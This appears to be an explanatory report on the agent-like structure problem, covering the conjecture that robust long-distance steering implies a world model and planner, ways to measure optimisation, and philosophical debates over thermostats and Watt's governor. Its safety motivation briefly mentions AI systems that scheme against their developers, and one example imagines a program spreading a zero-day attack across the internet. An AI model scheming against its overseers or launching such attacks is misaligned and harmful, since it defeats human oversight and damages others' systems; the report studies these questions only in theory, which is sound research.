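# Can a system steer distant parts of the world without a world model or a planner?

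## The conjecture and where it came from

The agent-like structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what an agent is and what must be happening inside one. A person in Leeds can arrange a birthday party in Lisbon. She needs some idea of who lives where, when the restaurant opens and what happens if a flight is late, and she needs a series of steps that gets everybody to the same table. A virus that starts spreading in Leeds can make most people in Lisbon ill a few weeks later. Both produce a fairly specific result in a distant city, but only the party seems to require a model of that city and a plan for changing it.

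The conjecture is that the party is the normal case, and that anything that can reliably push distant parts of the world into a narrow range of conditions almost certainly contains a world model and a process that searches for plans. If that is right, the virus is either a rare exception or isn't doing the kind of thing the conjecture covers.

### The wording

The conjecture is usually stated in the form Thomas Kwa gave it in 2022, when he offered a prize for a proof. John Wentworth was working towards the same result, and his *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) quotes and amends Kwa's statement. Kwa conjectured that a system that "steers" distant parts of the world into a fairly small share of the conditions they could be in is very likely "consequentialist", meaning that it has an internal world model and a search process. This is separate from the ethical sense of the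 word. Kwa qualified "very likely" as "probability approaching 1 with increasing model size / optimization power / whatever", which leaves open exactly what has to increase.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting under the post, argued that the premise should cover only steering that holds up against serious interference, and suggested putting "robustly" in front of "steers". Wentworth replied that he had meant to include robustness, and was so used to assuming it that he hadn't noticed it was missing from Kwa's text. He then edited the post. The corrected conjecture is that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space very probably contains a world model and a planner. A world model is roughly a part of the system that represents its surroundings, takes in observations and can be queried about what would happen. A planner (the "search process" of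 the sources) takes in a goal and returns a plan for it.

The conjecture allows for exceptions, which should become rarer as the systems get bigger or steer harder. Wentworth explains that the qualification about probability is mainly there to allow compression arguments. These argue that a system with limited storage can't hold a separate ready-made response for every situation, so if it copes with a great many situations, it must be generating its responses from something more compact. A world model plus a planner is the obvious candidate, but most of the work in proving the conjecture is showing that it is the only candidate, or even the usual one.

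What follows relies on three terms. The first is state space, the set of all configurations that a part of the world could be in. Suppose the party has ten guests, and at nine o'clock each of them could be at home, at the airport, on a tram, in the wrong restaurant or in the right one. With five possible places for each guest, there are 5¹⁰ configurations, a little under ten million. Exactly one of them has all ten guests in the right restaurant, and 41 have at least nine there. If the host is content with nine or more, those 41 are the target region, and "steering into a small part of the state space" means getting the guests into one of them.

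A policy is a rule that sets a system's actions according to what it has observed. Someone who walks through a hedge maze keeping her left hand on the hedge is following a policy, because what she touches determines where she turns. Alex Altair, who restated the problem in 2024, uses the word for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent, to avoid assuming that it is one.

A behavioural claim is about what a system does, while a structural claim is about how it is organised inside. Suppose two children both answer "fifty-six" when a teacher asks for seven times eight. One has memorised the table, and the other adds up eights very fast. That both children answer correctly is a behavioural claim. That one of them adds is a structural claim, and the teacher can't establish it just by hearing correct answers to that one question. The conjecture has a behavioural premise and a structural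 conclusion, which makes it both interesting and difficult. Wentworth gives "no credit" to a theorem that a system behaves as if it had a world model, and he gives zero to several well-known results for exactly that reason.

### From a question to a prize

The idea has forerunners well outside agent foundations, as Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* points out. (Dovetail is a research group that works on Altair's version.) Within the field, it began with a short 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He considered the question badly specified and also gave a longer, less strict version in which the architecture could be in the system's past.

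Two years later the question became part of a larger research programme. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed that researchers look for theorems about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or a market in which unprofitable firms fail. A later post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the general form of these theorems: agents selected under a given criterion have a given property, such as a world model, general-purpose search or modularity.

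Wentworth wanted these theorems to establish the "type signature" of an agent, a term borrowed from programming. It covers what the main components are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system they are part of. Any one theorem will normally assume some of this and derive the rest. His worked example is the coherence theorems, which apply to a decision-maker facing bets. They assume that no other strategy available to it dominates the one it follows, meaning roughly that none would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They show that its choices are then equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, which it updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. The components are therefore a utility function and a probability distribution, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. The theorems establish only behavioural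 equivalence, meaning that the decision-maker acts as though it had those components, and leave open how they relate to the physical system. Wentworth lists this as one of the ways existing theorems fall short of what he wants.

He also suggested working from biology. For example, organisms that stay fixed in one spot don't usually evolve brains, and he asked whether somebody could turn that into a general theorem about agents. One of his open questions about type signatures is almost word for word the same as Garrabrant's. He expected most near-term theorems to settle one narrow aspect each, and the core ideas to eventually come together in a handful of fundamental theorems, perhaps just one.

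Kwa's statement is an attempt to write down what that single theorem might look like, and he called it the ultimate goal of Wentworth's series of posts *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. He put up 5,000 dollars. To collect the whole sum, a claimant had to find a precise statement of the theorem and beat Wentworth to a full proof; a disproof would also do, if it came with a proof of some well-motivated weaker statement. Partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The bounty was to shrink to zero as the series neared completion, over about twelve months. (Dovetail's page credits the bounty to Wentworth, but Wentworth's own post attributes it to Kwa.)

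There seems to be no public record that Kwa paid any of it. A small award for partial progress could easily have gone unrecorded. A full award is very unlikely, because in the spring of 2024, when the offer should have expired, people working on the problem were still trying to find a statement precise enough to prove.

Wentworth's 2022 post came out of the prize. Other people had asked him to judge submissions for their own prizes, and he expected to spend most of the judging telling entrants that they had solved a different problem, so he wrote down what would count as a solution. The framework should be rich enough to represent the everyday world, including its hidden parts, and should be able in principle to describe neural networks and living organisms. The second requirement makes viruses and animal species fair test cases, even though they are far from anything a programmer would call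 an agent.

### The 2024 restatement

In early 2024, Altair led a team of six that worked on the problem part-time for a few months at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings volunteers together for short research projects. The team produced a more careful account of what a theorem would have to say, but not a theorem itself. Altair (2024) calls this account "a loose formalism" in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

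The set-up consists of a policy and an environment. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and emits an action. The environment then takes in the action, updates its own state and emits the next observation. The policy never sees the environment's full state. Altair considers running every policy in some large class in every environment in another large class, scoring each policy on how things turned out, and discarding the low scorers. Altair then asks what internal structure the remaining policies have.

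The class of environments has to be varied, because a simple rule that isn't agent-like can succeed in a narrow one. If every environment is a maze without loops and policies are scored on getting out, the left-hand rule always succeeds. A worse problem is the giant look-up table, which lists every possible history of observations with the right action beside it. For any successful policy, there is a table that chooses the same actions but has no meaningful internal structure. Altair's remedy is to cap the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. With only two possible observations per step, thirty steps require more than a billion rows. A modest cap therefore excludes the tables and leaves policies that get the same results with a shorter description.

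The hoped-for theorem would put a floor under the amount of agent structure in whatever is left. Writing $s(\pi)$ for the degree of agent structure in a surviving policy $\pi$, it would supply a function $g$ such that

$$s(\pi) \ge g(t, \delta, \ell)$$

where $t$ is how long the policy ran, $\delta$ is how far its performance may fall short of the ideal, and $\ell$ is the cap on its description length. A look-up table would have $s$ at zero and an ideal agent would have it at the maximum. The inequality holds trivially if $g$ is always zero. The interesting hope is that $g$ climbs towards the maximum as $t$ grows, $\delta$ shrinks and $\ell$ comes down to about the length of a genuine agent (any lower, and nothing competent would fit under the cap). Altair is open about the possibility that it doesn't climb, because there may be a whole family of policies that perform perfectly in the limit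 with no agent structure at all.

Altair's restatement makes the task hard by requiring the policy to do well across many different environments, rather than by requiring it to act at a distance, as Kwa's version does. Altair notes that distance could be added back by scoring the policy on parts of the environment further and further away, but he suspects that the essential behaviour will show up without it. He also declines to call this a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a definite truth value and most of the objects in his formula, especially $s$, are not yet defined. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". In this report, "conjecture" is shorthand for that phrase and doesn't imply any more precision.

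*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) continues the wider programme with quantitative selection theorems, which state that an agent that performs well on average under uncertainty must have world models and a belief-like memory.

### Why it matters to the people working on it

A theorem of this kind would let someone infer what is inside a system from what it does. Wentworth's interest in this extends beyond AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discussed the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims up a sugar gradient towards the source. He complained that people describe the cell in terms of goals and world models, but their actual models of it are simple dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop, and they have no method for deriving the goals from these dynamics.

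Altair and Dovetail see AI safety as the main use for the conjecture. Many arguments about dangerous AI describe a particular kind of system, such as one that schemes against its developers, and then informally estimate what share of possible systems would be like that. Altair wants to make those estimates mathematically rigorous. He contrasts this with interpretability research, which starts from the individual parts of a trained network and works upwards. Dovetail adds that developers already measure how well their systems perform, so they could use a theorem to convert a performance figure into a bound on how much of an agent the system is.

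Altair calls a disproof "equally exciting", though Wentworth sets a higher bar for a disproof than for a proof. According to Dovetail, if the conjecture is essentially false, systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and such systems would be less dangerous. That last claim is less certain than it looks, because a virus presumably has no planner and can still make a city sick. The absence of a planner might rule out one particular kind of danger, which comes from a system that can work out a new route to its goal when somebody blocks the old one.

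The virus example comes from the discussion under Wentworth's post, where Alex Flint asked whether a single system that steers distant things without a model or a planner would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth asked whether he had one in mind, such as a thermometer. Flint gave four examples, which he called "naive" cases that "don't really rule the conjecture out". A nuclear bomb very reliably puts many distant objects into a disordered state. A pathogen released in a large population might make everyone in it cough. A computer set to wait 24 hours and then run an automated attack, using a Linux flaw that the developers don't yet know about, could take over machines across the internet. An animal species, after generations of natural selection, can spread from where it began and alter each new environment it colonises.

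## What counts as steering a distant part of the world

Testing an example against the conjecture requires knowing how far away the steered part must be, how small the target region is, and what the steering has to withstand. Wentworth mostly answered the first two questions in 2022. The third is less settled, although that condition excludes most of the trivial cases.

### Distance

Wentworth proposed counting only a system's effects on things far away from itself, which he called optimisation at a distance. Steering its own behaviour can't be what makes a system interesting, because any object can be said to do that perfectly. For example, if we count everything that passes from a rock to its surroundings as the rock's "actions", we can claim that the rock optimises perfectly for acting exactly as it does. Yet throwing the rock into a messy room leaves the room as messy as it was, whereas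 a person left there sometimes tidies it.

Wentworth defines "far away" by picturing the world as a causal graph, a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows one variable directly influencing another. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of other variables lie between them. In the Lisbon example, the layers could be snapshots of the world at every minute between the host's first email and nine o'clock on the night of the party. Distance therefore covers time as well as space, and a system can be far from its own future. When a reader objected that bacteria follow chemicals right beside them, Wentworth replied that a bacterium is steering its own future state, which is far from its current actions.

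More exactly, each layer should be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between what is inside it and everything outside. For example, the contents of a sealed box can affect the rest of the world only through the walls, or through the state they are in when somebody closes or opens the lid. Wentworth formulates distance in terms of nested blankets. He sets no minimum number of layers, and there are usually many ways to draw them, so distance is a matter of degree.

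Adam Shimi first suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter. In *Locality of goals*, Shimi (2020) puts the system at the centre of a causal graph and measures how far out one has to look to check whether it has reached its goal. If the goal is "my sensor reads 23", one only has to check the sensor. One has to check the room for "keep the room at 23 degrees", and the whole world for "nobody dies of cancer".

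Wentworth at first resisted the suggestion. If we score each of the host's actions by how good a party it would lead to on average, then she is optimising her own actions, just like the rock, and distance seems to make no difference. He later decided that although all steering of distant things is also steering of nearby things, much nearby steering has no effect further away.

### What survives the journey

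Most of what a system does has no detectable effect far away. When a person types, for example, her hair bumps against air molecules, but nobody in a distant city will ever be able to detect this. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) explains why, using the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Each whisper can lose information about the original message but can't add any. Since the amount of information can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off, and once it nearly has, each further whisper loses almost nothing. Whatever remains after a very long line is therefore something the players pass on almost perfectly, such as the rough length of the message.

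The same is true of a box of gas. Collisions soon erase information about where each molecule was, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change, and these are what you need to predict how the gas will behave much later.

Information can also survive through copying, even when every copy is imperfect. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, then does the same with each copy, and so on. Each cut is typically a millimetre out, so any one line of descent drifts further from the original length. The average length of all the strings in a generation stays close to the original, because the new errors increasingly cancel out as the strings multiply. They add half a square millimetre of variance to the average in the first generation, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third, and the total never exceeds one.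 The average is therefore typically no more than about a millimetre out after any number of generations. This will matter for things that spread by copying themselves.

A commenter called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to showing that nobody can keep losing information for ever. That seems fair. The theorem doesn't show how to find what survives in a particular system, and it describes a limit of infinitely many layers, whereas Leeds and Lisbon are finitely many layers apart.

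Wentworth proposes defining a system's actions as the small summary of its behaviour that still makes a difference far away. The host's actions are then her messages and bookings, not the warmth of her fingers on the keyboard. It also matters less whether the system's boundary is drawn around her body or includes her laptop, because the summary is nearly the same either way. Something physically tiny, such as a virus in somebody's breath, can still be part of the summary.

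### Measuring the target

The host's target region was 41 configurations out of nearly ten million. People in the field have long converted such ratios into bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then takes the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome. Each halving of that share counts as one bit. In an example from Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

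Wentworth's measure needs no ranking, which suits a conjecture whose premise doesn't mention preferences. It compares two probability distributions over the outcomes. One describes what happens with the system at work. The other, the reference distribution, describes what would happen if the system weren't steering. The bits of optimisation are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$D = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{opt}) \, \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid \text{opt})}{P(x \mid \text{ref})}$$

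For each outcome $x$, we take the base-two logarithm of the factor by which the system multiplies the probability of $x$. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities when the system is operating.

In Wentworth's example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of the 16 slots in a box. Somebody turns the box on its side, shakes it and puts it down, so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. The probability of each of those slots rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a factor of four, and the base-2 logarithm of four is two. The other twelve slots now have zero probability and contribute nothing to the average, so the average is two bits, which is equivalent to halving the number of possible slots twice.

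### Why the bits can't grow

Suppose the box then goes into a van, and there is a 50% chance that a bump throws the marble into a random slot. Each of the four lower slots now has a probability of 5/32, and each of the others has 1/32. If nobody had tipped the box, every slot would still have 1/16. The formula gives about 0.45 bits, so the journey has removed more than three-quarters of the steering.

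Wentworth proved that the number of bits cannot grow from one layer to the next. The system's direct outputs are $M_0$, and the layers beyond them are $M_1$, $M_2$ and so on. The proof assumes that the two cases differ only in the system, so the rule that produces each layer from the one before, $P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$, is the same in both.

Take two neighbouring layers together. The divergence for a pair always equals the divergence for one member plus the average divergence that remains in the other once the first is known. Starting with the earlier layer gives

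$$D(M_i, M_{i+1}) = D(M_i) + D(M_{i+1} \mid M_i) = D(M_i)$$

because the rule for getting from one layer to the next is the same in both cases, which makes the second term zero. Starting with the later layer gives

$$D(M_i, M_{i+1}) = D(M_{i+1}) + D(M_i \mid M_{i+1}) \ge D(M_{i+1})$$

because a divergence is never negative. The left-hand sides are the same quantity, so $D(M_i) \ge D(M_{i+1})$. The same argument applies at every step outwards, so the bits in the system's direct outputs put a ceiling on the bits anywhere further away.

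This is a standard textbook result, closely related to the second law of thermodynamics. It depends on each layer being a complete blanket. If the first layer contained only the host's emails, but she had also telephoned two of the guests, those guests' arrival would show steering that the emails couldn't account for, and the number of bits would seem to have increased.

One reader tested his understanding on an online video game. The player has about 10,000 yes-or-no key inputs a second and an hour to make something absurd happen, such as everyone in the game falling over dead at once, which gives her 36 million inputs. If the reference distribution is random key-pressing, she can exert at most 36 million bits, so anything she can bring about for certain must already have had a probability of at least 1 in $2^{36{,}000{,}000}$. This limit is very loose, because she would probably run out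 of ideas long before she reached it.

The measure is about how precisely a system selects an outcome, so an enormous outcome that was fairly likely anyway scores low. This is why the ceiling holds even when a small input has huge effects. A few lines of code sent to a remote server contain very few bits. They might start a superintelligence that transforms the world, but the sender couldn't choose what the world would turn into without writing a good deal more.

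### Compared with what?

The figure of 36 million is based on the assumption that a player who isn't steering presses keys at random. Other readers pointed out that a game usually receives no input when people walk away from it. If the reference distribution is "press nothing", pressing even one key has a probability of zero. The formula then divides by zero, the player's bits become infinite, and the ceiling no longer rules anything out. One of these readers thought the bound was no better with random pressing, because it was then too obvious to need a theorem. If every sequence of keys has at least a small chance of occurring by accident, so does anything the sequence causes.

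This is a bigger problem for the ceiling than for the measure. Even with nobody at the keyboard, there is some tiny chance that a server fault kills every character, so the number of bits at the far end can still be finite. But that number depends heavily on the reference. For the same party, getting at least nine of the ten guests to the right restaurant takes about 18 bits if each would otherwise have been equally likely to be in any of the five places, and about 56 if each had independently had one chance in a hundred of turning up there uninvited.

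*How to measure optimisation power*, an early post on Yudkowsky's measure, already questioned what a phrase like "a million random tries" means. A commenter under MacDermott's post argued that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem", because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and one must already know that to choose the right default. Another commenter worried that someone who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would never see any optimisation. The reply was that the measure should use the surprise of someone who assumes no optimiser is present.

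Wentworth's proof works for any reference distribution, so he leaves the choice open. One could use uniform randomness, for example, or compare a trained neural network with the same network before training. For the conjecture, the natural reference is the world without the system, which is the comparison used for the rock in the messy room. People will still disagree about the exact number of bits, but few disputes over possible counterexamples are likely to depend on whether a system exerts 18 bits or 56.

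### Robustness

If every flight lands on schedule, a host who books ten taxis for fixed times will get ten guests to the restaurant, and so will a host who follows the arrivals board and rebooks. The bit count for that night is the same for both, so the premise needs the word "robustly" to distinguish them.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a wide set, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Builders with a blueprint also qualify, because they would rebuild a wall that disappeared overnight. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a nudge puts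 it into a different orbit and it stays there.

Flint grades robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Unlike the conjecture's premise, his definition treats the thing that steers and the thing it steers as a single closed system, and he thinks there is often no answer to which is which. A growing tree, for example, has no separate optimising and optimised parts. The conjecture needs that division because its conclusion is about what the steering part contains. Dovetail reserves "optimizer" for cases in which one can attribute the optimisation to a particular region.

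Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Flint's essay, objected that it leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, she argued, bacteria would count as optimising for infection and runaway global warming as optimising for heat. Altair's restatement largely answers this objection because it requires a policy to do well across many environments.

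Under Wentworth's post, Ruthenis proposed an even harder test, in which a thermostat must keep a room at a set temperature while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool it down. An ordinary thermostat would fail because it responds only to its sensor, so anyone who wanted the room cold could hold a candle under the sensor and wait for the room to cool. Shimi quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the same device, wired to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

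How hard it is to steer part of the world depends on what disturbs it. If the surroundings never change, a heater left on at the right setting is enough to keep a room warm. If the disturbances are random but familiar, such as cold nights and open doors, the room needs a thermostat. Unforeseen kinds of disturbance are harder to handle. A thermostat can't help if the fuel supplier goes bankrupt or a tree comes through the roof, but a competent caretaker can borrow an electric heater or nail up a tarpaulin. The hardest case is an adaptive opponent, who watches what the caretaker does and chooses the next attack accordingly. The caretaker can be lucky with falling trees, because most weak points never get hit, but an opponent looks for those weak points.

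How plausible the conjecture is depends on how much of this the word "robustly" includes. If coping with random disturbance is enough, a thermostat steers robustly, and only the distance requirement keeps it from being a counterexample. If the system has to beat any opponent, the premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it is hard to describe getting around arbitrary obstacles without describing a planner. Wentworth accepts that a solution may add conditions, but somebody then has to judge whether they are too restrictive, and he hasn't said how much robustness he had in mind. The most useful reading is probably that the system must cope with unforeseen disturbances, since this excludes the thermostat without requiring an opponent.

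Ruthenis added that the target has to be exposed to the world. If it is shielded from nearly everything, simple rules are often enough to hold it steady.

### A rock, a ball and a black hole

A rock has almost no effect on anything distant in space. Its own future is distant in time, however, and a rock on a beach will probably still be the same rock next year, which is a very specific arrangement of atoms. Wentworth introduced distance to exclude rocks, but distance alone can't do that if a bacterium's future state counts as far away, because the rock's then does too. Flint's definition excludes the rock because it starts as a rock and stays one, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states. The rock also doesn't recover from damage, since its pieces don't reassemble if somebody breaks it with a hammer. Wentworth also says that the missing ingredient is robustness, which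 his account of distance didn't cover.

A ball rolling into a valley meets Flint's definition. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and returns there if somebody kicks it. But it recovers only from familiar kinds of disturbance, and a fence across the slope will stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and which can lift the ball over the fence. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory, however, could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. A hillside is much harder to break than a planner, so the robustness that matters for the conjecture must be against changes in the surroundings, rather than damage to the system itself. The valley also acts only on a ball that is touching it, so it isn't steering anything distant in space.

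The black hole is a harder case. A commenter under Wentworth's post said it "literally" steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space, with no model or search process inside. Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so even a hostile civilisation couldn't retrieve something that had crossed it. The black hole therefore steers against an adaptive opponent without planning.

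It is less clear that the target region is small. The matter ends up in a tiny volume, but physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, so a vast number of internal states are compatible with the same outward appearance. The bigger problem is that a black hole has very little control over where distant things go, even though it has complete control over what has already fallen in. Far from a black hole, its gravity is the same as that of any other object of equal mass. If the Sun became a black hole, the Earth would stay in the same orbit, and a nudge would put it into a slightly different orbit rather than send it inevitably towards the hole.

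## What counts as containing a world model and a planner

Nobody thinks a black hole contains a world model or a planner, so the only question it raises for the conjecture is whether it steers distant parts of the world. Thermostats, bacteria and trained neural networks also raise the question of whether they contain a model, because people disagree about what counts as containing one.

### The structural definition

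Wentworth defines a planner as anything that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. A satnav, for example, gives the driver a route to any address in Portugal she types in, and nothing else about her, such as her mood or her reason for going, affects the route.

He also requires that this exchange sum up everything that passes between the planner and the rest of the system. The goal and the plan then form a Markov blanket around the planner. Once we know which address the driver typed and which route came back, knowing what the satnav's processor did in between tells us nothing more about the rest of the car. In symbols,

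$$I(\text{inside}; \text{outside} \mid \text{goal}, \text{plan}) \approx 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, in this case after we have taken the goal and the plan into account. For Wentworth, this isolation is what makes the planner a feature of the system's structure and not just a way of describing its behaviour.

The sign is "approximately equal" because the blanket can leak noise, as long as it doesn't leak information. Wentworth's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in his brain's world model. The ray comes from outside and gets past the blanket, but the flipped bit gives the rest of the brain no information about the world. If a satnav gave longer routes whenever the driver was angry, information about the driver's mood would be bypassing the blanket, and the satnav would no longer be a separate planner in this sense.

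The world model should also be a subsystem with a blanket around it, though Wentworth is less sure what crosses the boundary. Observations go in and probably update the model's state. The planner should be able to run queries on the model, but he calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". The goal probably also contains a pointer into the model. When the host in Leeds wants everybody at the restaurant, "the restaurant" has to refer to something in her model of Lisbon, because her planner has access to the building only through that model.

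If only goals and plans cross the planner's boundary, the planner can't query the world model. Either the queries and answers have to count as part of the blanket, or we have to draw a single blanket around the planner and the model together. Wentworth doesn't say which, so we have some freedom in deciding where the parts begin and end.

Wentworth is firmer that "search" doesn't have to mean listing every possible action and scoring the consequences of each, though many people read it that way. He calls that "brute-force search". Suppose the host has to put each of ten guests on one of twenty flights. There are 20¹⁰ combinations, about ten trillion, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about four months. But if the best flight for each guest doesn't depend on which flights the others take, she can choose each one separately, which takes only 200 checks. Both methods take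 the same goal and return an equally good plan, so both are planners by Wentworth's definition. A system can therefore have a planner even if nobody can find a list of options inside it.

A commenter under Wentworth's post wondered whether a powerful system would need to search in a world model, since it could convert its problem into a different one and solve that. For example, the host could turn her seating plan into a puzzle about colouring dots so that no two joined dots match, and give it to a program that has no information about the guests. The program would then search in something that isn't a model of the world. But the process as a whole still seems to need a world model, because drawing the lines between the dots requires knowing which guests can't stand each other, and the colours then have to be turned back into seats.

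*Towards a formalization* lists slightly different parts. In Altair's working hypothesis, an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The world model starts with no information about which world the agent is in and updates roughly according to Bayes' rule. The planning module somehow generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The agent then takes the action whose predicted outcome is best according to its values. Altair expects the idea to cover a much larger class of structures than ideal utility maximisers, including ones that only resemble them.

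The satnav meets Wentworth's definition but not Altair's. It has a map and finds routes, so it contains a world model and a planner. Altair's definition also requires the system to have its own values, which for a satnav would mean a built-in destination rather than one the driver chooses. The conjecture is only about whether a system contains a world model and a planner, so what follows uses Wentworth's definition.

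### Three readings of "contains a model"

Much of the disagreement about particular cases comes from people using the same words for claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that a system's actions carry information about its surroundings. Suppose a room is too cold half the time, and a thermostat runs the heater at exactly those times. Anyone who can hear the heater knows whether the room is too cold, so the action carries one bit. A policy like this is sighted, while a blind policy acts independently of the state of its surroundings, like a heater on a timer in a room whose temperature is unrelated to the clock.

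A stronger claim is that someone could recover a model from the policy. For example, a Lisbon taxi driver might have memorised thousands of routes without ever seeing a map. A passenger who rode with him to enough destinations could draw a street map from the turns he took. The map is implicit in how he drives, even if nothing in his head resembles one. Some theorems about competent agents show how to recover a model in roughly this way, and a giant look-up table would pass the same test.

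The strongest claim is that a distinct part of the system is the world model. Suppose one driver has memorised his routes, and another works out each route from a street map in his head. On an ordinary day, a passenger couldn't tell them apart. But when a street closes, the second driver changes one thing in his map and every route that used that street changes with it, while the first has to correct his memorised routes one at a time. To tell which driver a system resembles, we need to look inside it, or at least interfere with one part and see what else changes.

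Wentworth's conclusion is the strongest of these claims because it requires a subsystem with a blanket around it. Many arguments in this area need only a weaker claim. If the question is whether a system must sense its surroundings to steer them, it is enough for its actions to carry information. Learning about the environment by studying a successful policy requires a recoverable model, but it doesn't matter how the policy stores it. Finding a system's beliefs and reading or changing them requires a separate model. The worry that a system will find new routes when somebody blocks the old one is mainly about the planner, so evidence of a model alone won't settle it.

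Finding something in a system that correlates with the outside world might show that the system can sense that world, but it doesn't show that the system contains a world model in the sense the conjecture needs. Someone defending the conjecture may be tempted to accept this weaker standard, because when a critic produces a system with no apparent model, the defender can nearly always find such a correlation.

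### Thermostats and steam governors

Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch that turns on the heater. The heater's behaviour carries information about the room, and if we assume that the thermostat does its job, we can also recover from its policy a tiny model in which the heater warms the room and about 20 degrees is the right temperature. It is harder to say whether the bent strip is a model of the room. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same question about the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines.

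A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its steam pressure rises, but a factory needs it to run at a steady speed. Watt attached a vertical spindle to the engine's flywheel, with two hinged arms that each had a metal ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing out and up. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If the engine is too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens.

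At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where the effect of the spinning balances gravity. For arms of length $l$ on a spindle turning at $\Omega$ radians per second, that angle $\theta$ from the vertical satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 69 degrees at 70. A visitor with a protractor could therefore read the speed of the engine off the arms. This seems to make the angle a representation of the speed.

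In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that it isn't. He offered the governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that does the same job in distinct steps, using stored values. The computational governor measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how much the steam pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's governor has no separate steps because all its parts move at once.

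The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), quoted and answered each of van Gelder's four arguments. Van Gelder first pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word doesn't matter. Van Gelder himself explains that the arms rise when the flywheel speeds up and that this closes the valve, so his explanation relies on something that stands in for the speed. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use.

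Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed. On his account, a mercury column that correlates with temperature becomes a representation only when something has the job of using it, as the valve uses the angle in the governor.

Van Gelder then denied that there was even a proper correlation. Whenever the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel considered this a case of misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. He borrowed the philosopher Ruth Millikan's point that if we build an alarm for radiation leaks and there never is a leak, every alarm will be false but will still represent a leak.

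Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously and simultaneously affect each other, and he thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel disagreed, arguing that one thing can stand for another even if it is tightly coupled to it and helps to change it.

Bechtel seems to be right, at least on the narrow claim that the angle stands for the speed, but this gives the conjecture very little support. The angle of the arms carries only one piece of information, which is roughly how fast the engine is going now. It doesn't indicate what would happen if somebody doubled the load, or whether the boiler will run dry by noon. The governor has no planner either. An engineer can change the target speed by adjusting the linkage, but nothing in the device takes in a goal and returns a plan for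 it. By Wentworth's definition, the governor contains neither a world model nor a planner, even if Bechtel's whole reply is right.

Bechtel describes the arm angle as a very low-level representation and suspects that van Gelder was really arguing against higher-level ones, such as concepts and symbols. He mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's argument that some tasks need representations more than others. Long-range planning is one of them, because the objects and events involved aren't present to be sensed. Bechtel doesn't defend that argument, but it is close to the intuition behind the conjecture. Unlike the governor, which is bolted to the thing it controls, the host in Leeds can't see the restaurant.

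### The world as its own model

Roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar case in 1991 using mobile robots. Robots at the time typically spent most of their computing power combining camera signals into one coherent map before choosing an action. Brooks thought the map was a hindrance for simple kinds of intelligence. A robot can check where a chair is by sensing it, and the real chair is never out of date, so the robot can use the world itself as its model.

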